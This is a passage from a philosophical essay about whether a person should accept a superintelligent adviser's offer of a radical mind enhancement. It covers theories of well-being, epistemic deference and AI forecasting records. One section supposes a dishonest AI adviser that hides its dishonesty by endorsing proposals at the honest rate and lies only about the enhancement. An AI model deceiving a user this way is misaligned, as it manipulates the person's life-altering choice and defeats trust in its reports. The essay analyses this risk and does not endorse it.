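Pettigrew treats the decision as a group decision. He calls a person "a corporate entity", a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. For each option, you take a weighted average of the value that each self would give to the resulting life, then choose the option with the highest average. If the outcome is uncertain, you use these averages to calculate expected value.

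Say that declining is worth 0 to Ana both now and later. She values the change at −5, and the later Ana would value it at +20. If we leave out her past selves and give her present self a weight of *w*, accepting is worth

*w* × (−5) + (1 − *w*) × 20 = 20 − 25*w*.

This is zero when *w* is 0.8, so Ana should decline only if her present self has more than 80% of the weight. With equal weights, accepting is worth 7.5.

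Pettigrew's method can rank outcomes differently from how glad you would later be of them. He shows this with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Only with the second menu would you be glad you got your dessert instead of the other one, but the first menu is obviously better. Pettigrew judges an outcome by how much you value what you actually get.

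Most of the difficulty is in choosing how much weight to give the values of your past, present and later selves. Equal weights can justify giving in to almost anything, even though they look fair. Suppose you can either reduce the oppression in your society, which all three selves would value at 6, or learn to love the society as it is, which your past and present selves would value at only 2 but your later self would value at 18. The averages are 6 and about 7.3, so under equal weights you should learn to love the society. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to your present ones, at least on the matters at stake.

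If Ana's later self had a fixed weight, an enhancement could always be rated the better choice by making her ecstatic enough. Pettigrew's proposal gives less weight to a later self with more extreme values, which tends to cancel this effect.

However, the same proposal also protects bad values. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares two people making binding decisions about their pensions. Fernando wants 10% of his pension to go to charity but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. If they weight by closeness, Fernando should commit the money to charity and Fernanda should commit it to portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's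 method also allows this, since it requires only that the weights add up to one. For the same reason, it gives Ana little guidance until she decides how much her later self should count.

Paul raises two objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The first is that Pettigrew treats a future self as a third party. He combines the preferences of Ana's present and later selves much as a committee combines those of its members. But Ana's later self is supposed to be Ana, and the decision is hard because it is unclear whether she can think of that woman as herself. I think this objection has some force. If Ana gives a fifth of the weight to a woman she regards as a stranger, she is being generous to someone else rather than looking after her own interests.

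The second objection is that the two selves may not use the same scale. The same preferences can be represented by larger or smaller numbers, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the later Ana's +20 equals only +4 on the present Ana's scale. Then accepting breaks even when the present self has about 44% of the weight. With equal weights, accepting is worth −0.5, so Ana should decline.

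Pettigrew's solution is to have a person compare differences. The later Ana might say that her liking for mathematics had grown by the same amount as she used to prefer a free Sunday over a working one. Two suitable comparisons are enough to put both selves on one scale. This seems feasible for someone who has changed careers. But the later Ana has to remember accurately how strong her old preferences were, and an enhancement that altered both her memory and her feelings might leave her unable to do so.

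### What a better-informed Ana would want

Each standard so far relies on the wishes of someone who might be badly informed. Ana, for example, may dislike the enhanced life only because she has misunderstood it. Railton (1986) proposed a standard in *Moral Realism* that corrects for this. He imagines a version of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place.

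Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

It matters that Railton asks what A+ would want for A. Otherwise the theory would give strange results, because becoming fully informed changes what a person needs. A fully informed tourist has no use for a map, but the actual tourist does. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's wording as an attempt to avoid this kind of mistake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that on this account a person's good rests on natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. So the claim that Ana's life would be better could be true even if neither Ana now nor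 Ana afterwards agreed. (Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition starts from a similar idea.)

David Sobel doubted in 1994 that anyone could be as well informed as the theory requires. To compare lives, Ana-plus would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived them one after another, each would affect how she saw the next, and she could not properly live some of them while remembering the others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are open to her. Ana-plus could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is far from clear that she would then have a single settled point of view. In a passage that Villiger quotes, Sobel wrote that experience can also show us the importance of facts we already knew, when we had been "dead to the import that we now find in them".

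Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. A shy person doesn't learn what sociable people get from a party just by attending one. To appreciate every life, Ana-plus would need traits that no single person could combine. If such a being were possible, it would be so unlike Ana that she could reasonably ask why its wishes should have any authority over her. Sobel suggested that Ana-plus might even see Ana's ordinary life as we would see a life with severe brain damage, and conclude that someone so limited would be better off dead. Hardly anyone would accept that as proof that Ana's life was bad for her.

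A superintelligence might overcome some of these limits, since it could keep far more lives in mind than any human and perhaps simulate a hundred informed Anas who had encountered the same lives in different orders. If ninety-eight of them wanted Ana to accept, it would matter less that none had a perfect view, but if only fifty-five did, there might be no fact about what an informed Ana would want. The superintelligence would still only be predicting what the ideal adviser would want. Its own wishes would not count, because Railton's A+ begins with A's own psychology and a superintelligence might have quite different concerns. Rosati's question about authority would also remain, however much computing power the superintelligence had.

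The enhanced Ana wouldn't fill the role either. She might know far more than Ana, but the procedure could also have changed what she cares about in ways unrelated to what she learned.

Railton later said in the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* that nobody can give machines "our value system", since people don't share one, but that a machine might be able to learn the most justified one. Such a machine could tell Ana which values were best justified, but that is a different question from what she would want if she were better informed.

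### Goods that don't depend on approval

All these standards depend on what some version of Ana wants. On objective accounts of well-being, some things are good for a person whether or not any version of her approves of them. Lists of these goods usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes a parallel dispute about reasons for action. Some philosophers think only a person's desires give her reasons, some think only facts about what is valuable do, and others accept both sources.

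An objective account would explain why a brainwashed person can be badly off while insisting she is happy. It would also explain, without adjusting the weights, what is wrong with choosing portraits over charity or learning to love oppression. Antti Kauppinen takes such a view about life choices. According to Villiger, he thinks people should choose "something objectively valuable that builds on our past efforts and experiences".

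The main objection is that a person could live such a life without caring about what is good in it. If the enhancement gave Ana knowledge and achievement that she never cared about, before or after, it is hard to see how her life would be better *for her*. Hybrid accounts try to meet this objection by counting something as good for a person only if it is worthwhile and the person values it. Another problem is deciding what belongs on the list. People wrote the existing lists with human lives in mind, and a superintelligence might add velling to them for reasons that Ana could not follow.

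The adviser would have to predict something different for each standard:

| Standard | What the adviser would have to predict |
|---|---|
| Present preferences | What the life would contain, in terms that Ana's present values apply to |
| Later approval | Whether she would approve, and whether she would have approved even if the result were bad |
| Weighted combination | How strongly each later Ana would value her life, on a scale shared with Ana now |
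| Ideal adviser | What a fully informed Ana would want for Ana as she is |
| Objective goods | How much friendship, knowledge and so on the life would contain, given a correct list |

Observers could eventually check whether Ana approved. They could never check the ideal adviser's wishes directly, because no fully informed Ana will ever exist.

Ana can ask the adviser how the enhancement does on each standard without first settling which one is right. If it comes out ahead on all five, the disagreement between philosophers doesn't matter for her decision. If it comes out ahead only on later approval, the adviser meant by "much better" only that she would be pleased.

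## When it is rational to defer to a better forecaster

Even if the adviser reports that the enhancement is better by all five standards, Ana still has to decide whether to believe the report. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is that people should believe a superintelligence where they can, because its beliefs are "(probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true".

Applying this principle to the offer takes several premises, some of which Bostrom leaves unstated:

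1. The adviser really is a superintelligence.
2. Its beliefs about how Ana's life would go are more likely to be true than hers.
3. It tells her what it believes.
4. There is a true answer to the question of whether the life would be better.
5. Ana should adopt whichever belief is most likely to be true.

Ana could easily be wrong about what kind of system is advising her. She can't follow its reasons, but a much weaker system could also produce reasons she can't follow. Even a real superintelligence might be worse than Ana on some questions, since Bostrom's principle covers only most topics.

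Bostrom had a good reason not to dwell on honesty. He starts the chapter where he states the principle by supposing that engineers can already give a superintelligence any goal they choose, in which case they could presumably make it honest. Ana can't assume that anyone has managed this.

He also applies the principle to questions of value. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and he would rather have a superintelligence help choose values than have its designers guess. This makes sense if such questions have answers. If there is no fact about whether Ana would have friends among the forty minds, a superintelligence can't be more likely than she is to get it right.

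Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the enhancement could turn out in ten ways, and Ana would guess the right one 10% of the time and the adviser 30% of the time. The adviser is three times as reliable as Ana but will probably be wrong. She would be foolish to prefer her own guess, but the adviser's may still be too unreliable to justify risking her mind.

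### What it means to treat someone as an expert

Philosophers have a formal rule for treating someone as an expert. Ana treats the adviser as an expert about a statement A if

P(A | the adviser's probability for A is x) = x.

In words, if she learned only that the adviser gave A a probability of 70%, she would give it 70% too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* gives Bas van Fraassen's version, where the expert is the person's own later self. Haim Gaifman suggested a more general reading in 1986. Spohn (2023) explains that Gaifman used the rule to define an expert about A, for you, as anyone whose probability for A you would adopt in this way.

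The rule also limits what Ana can believe before she asks. If she thinks the adviser is equally likely to answer 90% or 30%, her own probability must already be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If she is only 20% confident, she does not fully trust the adviser.

Gaifman's definition describes Ana's attitude, which she could also have towards a fortune-teller. A forecaster can also be useful without being an expert in this sense. If Ana believes that only 70% of the events the adviser forecasts at 90% happen, she should treat its 90% forecasts as 70%. Van Fraassen's version has an exception for people who expect their judgment to get worse. If Ana expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that she can drive, she shouldn't adopt that confidence now. She should be just as careful about adopting the beliefs she expects to have after the enhancement, unless she has independent reason to think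 it will leave her judgment intact.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Gaifman's rule fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose Ana wants to defer to whichever of two AI systems, North or South, is better informed, and North assigns an 80% probability to being the better informed one. If she supposes that North is better informed and adopts all its opinions, she has to be only 80% sure of what she is supposing, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

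One repair tells Ana to adopt the opinions an expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is too permissive. Imagine an expert that is 80% sure the enhancement is bad when it is in fact good, and 80% sure it is good when it is in fact bad. Anyone who learned which of these opinions the expert held could work out the truth. The repaired rule considers only what the expert would believe after learning this, so it lets Ana defer. But if the expert made an even bet for her on whether the enhancement was good, it would lose every time.

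Dorst and colleagues propose that Ana defers to an expert if she would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Suppose the adviser is 90% sure the enhancement is good whenever it is good, and 80% sure it is bad whenever it is bad. Ana, who thinks good and bad are equally likely, should be happy to let the adviser bet for her, because it would win every time even though it is never certain.

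They prove that this proposal is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. Under this rule, if Ana learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, her own estimate should be at least that number too. She doesn't have to match the expert exactly. The proposal is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

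The rule has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. In one of their examples, adapted here to the offer, the enhancement has three possible results, worth 29, −3 and −13 compared with staying as she is. The adviser has some evidence about which result will occur, so its probabilities depend on the actual result.

| Whose probabilities | Result worth 29 | Result worth −3 | Result worth −13 | Expected value of accepting |
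|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Adviser's, if the true result is 29 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Adviser's, if the true result is −3 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Adviser's, if the true result is −13 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

Ana trusts the adviser's probabilities here. If she learned that it gave some statement at least a certain probability, she would give it at least that probability too. But the adviser recommends accepting no matter which result is coming, so she learns nothing from the recommendation, and by her own figures she does slightly better to decline. This matters for the offer because "much better" is an estimate of a quantity, and someone can be good at predicting what will happen without being good at estimating how much it is worth.

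Ana also doesn't have to trust an expert about everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The essay *Local Trust* makes much the same point about a weather service that starts forecasting what Nvidia shares will cost in ten years. So Ana could let the adviser decide anything that depends only on how long she will sleep, and make the other decisions herself.

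Ana defers to the adviser only on probabilities. The value of each outcome is what it is worth to her. If she can't say what velling is worth to her, the adviser has to supply that value too, and she is then trusting it about much more than what will happen.

### Should the adviser's verdict replace Ana's reasons?

Suppose Ana has good grounds for treating the adviser as an expert, but also has reasons of her own, such as her sense that she would miss her Sundays with her sister. According to preemption, a view Linda Zagzebski developed from Joseph Raz's work on authority, an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this view AI preemptionism when the authority is an AI.

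The main argument for preemption is that if an authority has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. Suppose an adviser answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, Ana answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 41 of every 100 questions, and the adviser will be right on 38 of those and Ana on three. If Ana sides with herself in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls from 95% to about 86%.

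But people don't have to choose at random which forecasts to override. Suppose that on two questions in every hundred, Ana can see that the adviser is relying on someone else's medical file. On those two she is right 90% of the time and the adviser only 20%. If she overrides it only on those two, her accuracy rises to 96.4%, from the 95% she would get by always deferring. The track-record argument is therefore good advice only for someone who can't tell when the authority has gone wrong.

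Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. Authorities sometimes overlook a reason a layperson has. Because AI systems have performed well and their workings are hard to see, users may assume a system has already taken their reasons into account. Ana might never mention a promise she made to her sister because she assumes a superintelligence already knows about it.

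Preemption can also trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lange argues that this is harder to notice with AI, which can shape what its users read and doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. The point about self-doubt seems weaker for an adviser that gives probabilities, since a forecast of 60% expresses doubt. The influence on what users read is more serious. If Ana learns about enhancement mainly from the adviser, she may treat what she has read as independent support for its forecast, when most of it came from the adviser.

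His remaining objection is that under preemption people give up their own reasons and may get nothing in return. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with a machine's may not know which features of the scan mattered, so she can't explain the conclusion or adapt it if the patient's symptoms change. Ana has less to lose, because her many reasons concern her sister and she has none concerning velling.

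### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange defends a total evidence view, on which the machine's verdict is one reason to be weighed along with the user's own. By default, a user should defer strongly to a system that has earned authority in its field. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
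- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees, or
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this view is closer to preemption than it sounds, because a user who meets none of these conditions defers. On both views, too, a user should not adjust the forecast for reasons the system has already considered. If the adviser's 90% already allows for Ana's attachment to her sister, and she lowers it to 80% because of that attachment, she has counted the same reason twice.

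The condition about validated fields seems to rule out deferring to the adviser about the offer. Nobody has lived as one of forty minds that share their memories, so nobody can have checked the adviser's forecasts about such lives. A defender of the adviser could define the field more broadly, as predicting how satisfied people will be after medical procedures, so that its forecasts about hip replacements would count. Lange doesn't say how broadly to define a field, and for almost any new question, that choice determines whether the question falls inside it.

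The condition would be too strict if it required Ana to ignore the forecast. A doctor who has treated a thousand adults still knows something useful about the first child she sees. On Lange's view, a system's output contributes to a user's reasons, so Ana could raise her probability from 50% to 70% on the adviser's forecast, even if she would have raised it to 95% on a familiar question. He gives no formula for how far to move.

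A person offered an enhancement is poorly placed to notice bias in her adviser's forecasts. If the adviser tended to overrate enhancements by a fifth, she could not tell its mistakes from its insights. Someone who kept records on many clients might notice the tendency, but only after some of them had accepted enhancements.

Disagreement between authorities would be easier to see. Ana's sister is less reliable on brain surgery than the superintelligence, so Ana would have to ask another superintelligence. If it disagreed with the first, she would have a clear reason to wait. Agreement would mean less if both systems had learned from the same data, because they could then make the same mistakes.

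Lange suggests that users can tell the adviser about reasons it has missed and ask for a new assessment. If Ana mentions her promise and the forecast falls from 90% to 60%, the adviser had missed something important, and she should wonder what else it has missed. If the forecast stays at 90%, she can't tell from the number whether the adviser had already accounted for the promise or ignored what she said.

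### Listening without giving up judgement

Lange hopes that weighing a machine's verdict against their own reasons will let doctors and engineers keep their skills. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry more broadly about practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. People acquire good judgement by exercising it, and a person who lets machines make her decisions may gradually lose the ability to make them. This would be a loss even if the machines always decided well, because on Aristotle's view, using one's reason is part of living well.

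Some philosophers propose a compromise between this concern and Bostrom's principle, in which people use their own reason as much as possible and also heed a superintelligence, paying careful attention to its opinion without automatically adopting it. Ana would first reach her own judgement about the enhancement. She would then try to understand the adviser's opinion and reasoning, compare that opinion with her own, and take the adviser's greater ability seriously wherever they differed. If someone objected that this wastes effort when the adviser is right anyway, she could reply that people still walk to places they could reach faster by car, because walking is good for them.

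This is sensible advice for a choice between two jobs. It helps Ana less with the offer, because she can't follow the adviser's reasoning however carefully she attends to it. If she always follows the adviser when they still disagree, she has thought about the question but deferred anyway. If she sometimes follows her own view, she will be wrong more often, unless she can tell when the adviser is mistaken. Unlike the walker, who gets some exercise and still arrives, Ana may have to choose between exercising her judgement and getting the better result.

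Ana would still benefit from writing down her own judgement first. If she records on Monday that she expects to hate sharing her memories, and the adviser has talked her out of that view by Friday, she can at least see how much her view has changed and ask why.

### A competent adviser may not be an honest one

So far Ana has mostly been judging whether the adviser's beliefs are accurate. The expert rule applies when she learns the adviser's actual probability, but she learns only the probability it reports.

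Suppose she is 90% sure that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser would endorse half of all proposals, and a dishonest one would endorse every proposal. The adviser now endorses the enhancement. Out of 1,000 cases like this, 900 would involve an honest adviser, which would endorse 450 of the proposals, and 100 would involve a dishonest one, which would endorse all 100. So Ana's probability that the adviser is honest should now be

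450 / (450 + 100) ≈ 82%.

The endorsement has made her less sure of the adviser's honesty, even though nothing about it was suspicious. If the adviser endorsed a second, unrelated proposal, her confidence would fall to 69%, and after a third it would fall to 53%. A single rejection would make her certain that the adviser was honest, because a dishonest one never rejects anything.

A cleverer dishonest adviser would take advantage of this. If it also endorsed half of all proposals, neither its endorsements nor its rejections would move Ana from 90%. It could give good advice for years and lie only about the enhancement.

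The same figures show how far competence can make up for doubts about honesty. Suppose that half of all proposals are good and that an honest adviser never makes a mistake, so it endorses only the good ones. A dishonest adviser endorses everything, so half of what it endorses is good. Of the 550 endorsements, 500 are for good proposals (450 from honest advisers and 50 from dishonest ones), so an endorsement should raise Ana's confidence that the enhancement is good from 50% to about 91%. Greater intelligence could not raise it further, because the honest adviser is already perfect. The remaining 9% comes entirely from the chance that the adviser is dishonest.

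Whether a 91% chance of a good result is enough depends on how bad a bad result would be. If Ana's present life is worth 50, a good enhancement 100 and a bad one −500, accepting is worth about 45, so she should decline. Accepting is worth even less if the adviser also designs the proposals, because a dishonest adviser might then put forward only harmful ones. In that case the enhancement would be good only if the adviser was honest, so the chance of a good result would be 82% and accepting would be worth about −9.

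Evidence of honesty can therefore help Ana more than further evidence of skill. Suppose an honest adviser judges 95% of proposals correctly, whether they are good or bad, and a dishonest one still endorses everything. If Ana is 90% sure her adviser is honest, an endorsement makes her about 87% confident that the enhancement is good. If an honest adviser were always right, her confidence would rise to 91%. If its accuracy stayed at 95% but she were 99% sure her adviser was honest, her confidence would rise to 94%.

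### Taking someone's word about what is good

Even if Ana were certain that the adviser is competent and honest, many philosophers would be slower to accept its word that the life is good than its word about her sleep. Most of the debate about this kind of deference concerns morality. Alison Hills, in a 2009 paper on moral testimony, describes a woman who concludes that eating meat is wrong solely on the word of a reliable friend. Hills allows that the woman may know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which would let her explain why it is wrong and work out what to think about similar cases. Hills thinks we need that understanding to act well and for the right reasons.

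Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for anyone who believes in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, it isn't obvious why people should be more reluctant to defer to experts about them than about chemistry. One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. While a weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, people who want to improve their moral opinions usually have only those same opinions to check a moral adviser against.

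Defenders of moral testimony reply that people rely on it often and sensibly. A man who is furious with his brother may ask a fair-minded friend whether he is being unjust, because he knows that anger distorts his judgement. Paulina Sliwa has defended taking advice of this kind. David Enoch argues that when other people could be harmed, refusing to defer to someone more likely to be right exposes them to a greater risk of being wronged. Even if thinking it through yourself is admirable, that doesn't justify the added risk to them.

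These arguments apply differently to a choice about one's own good. Hills's concern with acting for the right reasons seems less pressing, since a person who takes the right medicine on her doctor's word is no worse off for not understanding it. The enhancement might even let Ana later understand the argument she had accepted on trust. But she would have to accept the enhancement first, and the procedure itself might cause her later agreement.

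Under Enoch's argument, Ana has more freedom to refuse than a parent or a minister does. If she trusts her own judgement and turns down a better life, she bears most of the loss. Parents who refuse a safe enhancement for their child, or accept a dangerous one, are taking a risk with someone else's life.

Identifying an expert is at least as serious a problem for Ana as it is in morality. She can ask the adviser about cases where she is confident, such as whether it is bad to be tortured or good to have a friend. Strange answers would give her reason to doubt it, while sensible ones would show that it agrees with her about familiar goods, which is some evidence that it is right about unfamiliar ones. But a system that had only learned what people say about torture and friendship would give the same sensible answers.

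She can take less on trust by asking the adviser only for facts and judging them herself. It could tell her how often she would see her sister and whether she would still want to, and she could decide how much that mattered. This works for goods she already recognises, but not for velling. If velling is most of what makes the enhanced life better, she has only the adviser's word that it is good.

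## What can be checked from the inside: track records and their limits

Ana would have more reason to believe the adviser if it had often been right before. One of Lange's conditions for deferring to a machine was that people had validated it in the relevant field, and people usually do that with a track record. Ana can keep one without following any of the adviser's reasoning, as long as she has its predictions and can find out what happened.

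### How to score a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking which came true. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better, whom he called superforecasters.

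A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the difference between that number and the stated probability, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose the adviser makes four forecasts about a neighbour's hip replacement:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
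|---|---|---|---|
| Walks unaided within a month | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Drives within two months | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Gets an infection | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Needs a second operation | 20% | Yes | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The errors add up to 0.75, so the score is 0.75 / 4, or about 0.19. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. Most of the adviser's error comes from the second operation, which it rated as unlikely.

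The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the adviser thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 90% to sound impressive, its expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for answering 50%. The score also rewards sharpness. In the town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning scores 0.21, while one who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01.

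A forecaster's score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is not impressive. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with one another, either on the same questions or after adjusting for difficulty.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It adjusts Brier scores for difficulty, then converts them to an index by subtracting the square root of the score from 1 and multiplying by 100. Answering 50% every time gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Without the difficulty adjustment, the hip forecasts would get about 57.

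In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these, from a company called Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference like the one observed about 41% of the time. By October, according to Harford, the best specialised systems scored 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. He adds that a forecaster could also get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened. This is much better than guessing but leaves a lot of room for improvement.

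Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

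Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes that the systems have caught up. It objects that ForecastBench's human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its other objection is harder to dismiss. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the probability given by the market price or crowd forecast before they answer. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions and, by its own account,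 relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, worked out what a forecaster would score by simply submitting the price:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
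| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out those two before the analysis, so it seems fair to test them separately. When tested that way, both beat the price.

The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". So although the critics are right about most of the AI entries, the best system probably adds about as much to the market as the best people do. Without the price, the baseline models did little better than a coin toss. These models lack the specialised systems' tools, but their result is still a warning for Ana, because there will be no market price for whether she would enjoy velling.

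### From those questions to Ana's

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how much worse they will do on other kinds of question, such as those about what would happen if some condition were met, about causes, or about the future of AI. The offer differs from the traditional questions in all these respects, and its forecast also covers a much longer period.

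In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May of that year. Ana wants to know about the next forty years. A record of forty-year forecasts would take at least forty years to build, and by then she will have lived most of the life she was asking about.

Old forecasts are of limited help. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many past attempts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This prediction could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Tetlock's work offers a little evidence that accuracy declines fairly slowly after the first year, but Ana could not infer much about forty years from a few years of slow decline.

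Before results are in, people may look for agreement among forecasters. Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three estimates may be based on the same discouraging history of cold vaccines, and nobody will know which was right until 2040.

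Ana also wants to compare her life with the enhancement to her life without it, but she will see only one of them. Forecasters can say what usually happens to people who accept, but this may differ from the effect of accepting. Suppose 100 unhappy people and 100 happy people receive offers like hers, and 90 of the unhappy people accept but only 10 of the happy ones do. Without the enhancement, 30% of the unhappy group and 90% of the happy group would be satisfied in five years, and the enhancement raises both figures by 10 points. Of the 100 people who accept, 36 + 10 = 46 end up satisfied. Of the 100 who decline, 3 + 81 = 84 do. A forecaster who gave these figures would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who used them as advice would turn down an enhancement that raises the satisfaction rate in both groups.

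The remedy here is to ask about happy and unhappy people separately. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this for every combination of ten or more variables, which would be far too tedious for people. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing questions about causes in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Ana's life can't be replayed this way. A randomised trial could measure the average effect on people like her, but some of them would first have to accept.

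Even after a life is complete, people may be unable to score a forecast about it, because they must first agree on whether the forecast came true. Agreement is easy if the forecast was of a second operation and difficult if it was of "a much better life". Ana's sister and the enhanced Ana might agree about every event of the forty years and still disagree about whether the adviser was right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI systems do on tasks with easily verified results and how they do on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. These systems may well improve, but someone will still have to judge their open-ended work, and there are no expert reviewers for the enhanced life.

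Good forecasters can fail when conditions change. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts did better. Alexander gives the example of top human and AI forecasters who, in summer 2026, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, and it solved one. A single surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but errors that mostly go in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

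Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) says that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay predicting the course of AI, was mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. Forecasters with a good average record can still be weak in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on which crowds of forecasters were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

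### What a thousand successes leave open

Suppose the adviser has made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions that people could check, and all of them were correct. Before seeing this record, Ana thought there was a 20% chance that the adviser was reliable everywhere, including on lives like the one it offers her. She gave a 5% chance that it was reliable only on the kinds of question people check, and a 75% chance that it was guessing.

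A guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting the first ten predictions right, so after ten successes Ana can almost rule out guessing. Her probability that the adviser is reliable everywhere rises from 20% to about 80%, and her probability that it is reliable only where checked rises from 5% to about 20%. The other 990 successes barely change these probabilities. Ana would expect all of them under either remaining explanation, so the odds stay at four to one in favor of the adviser being reliable everywhere.

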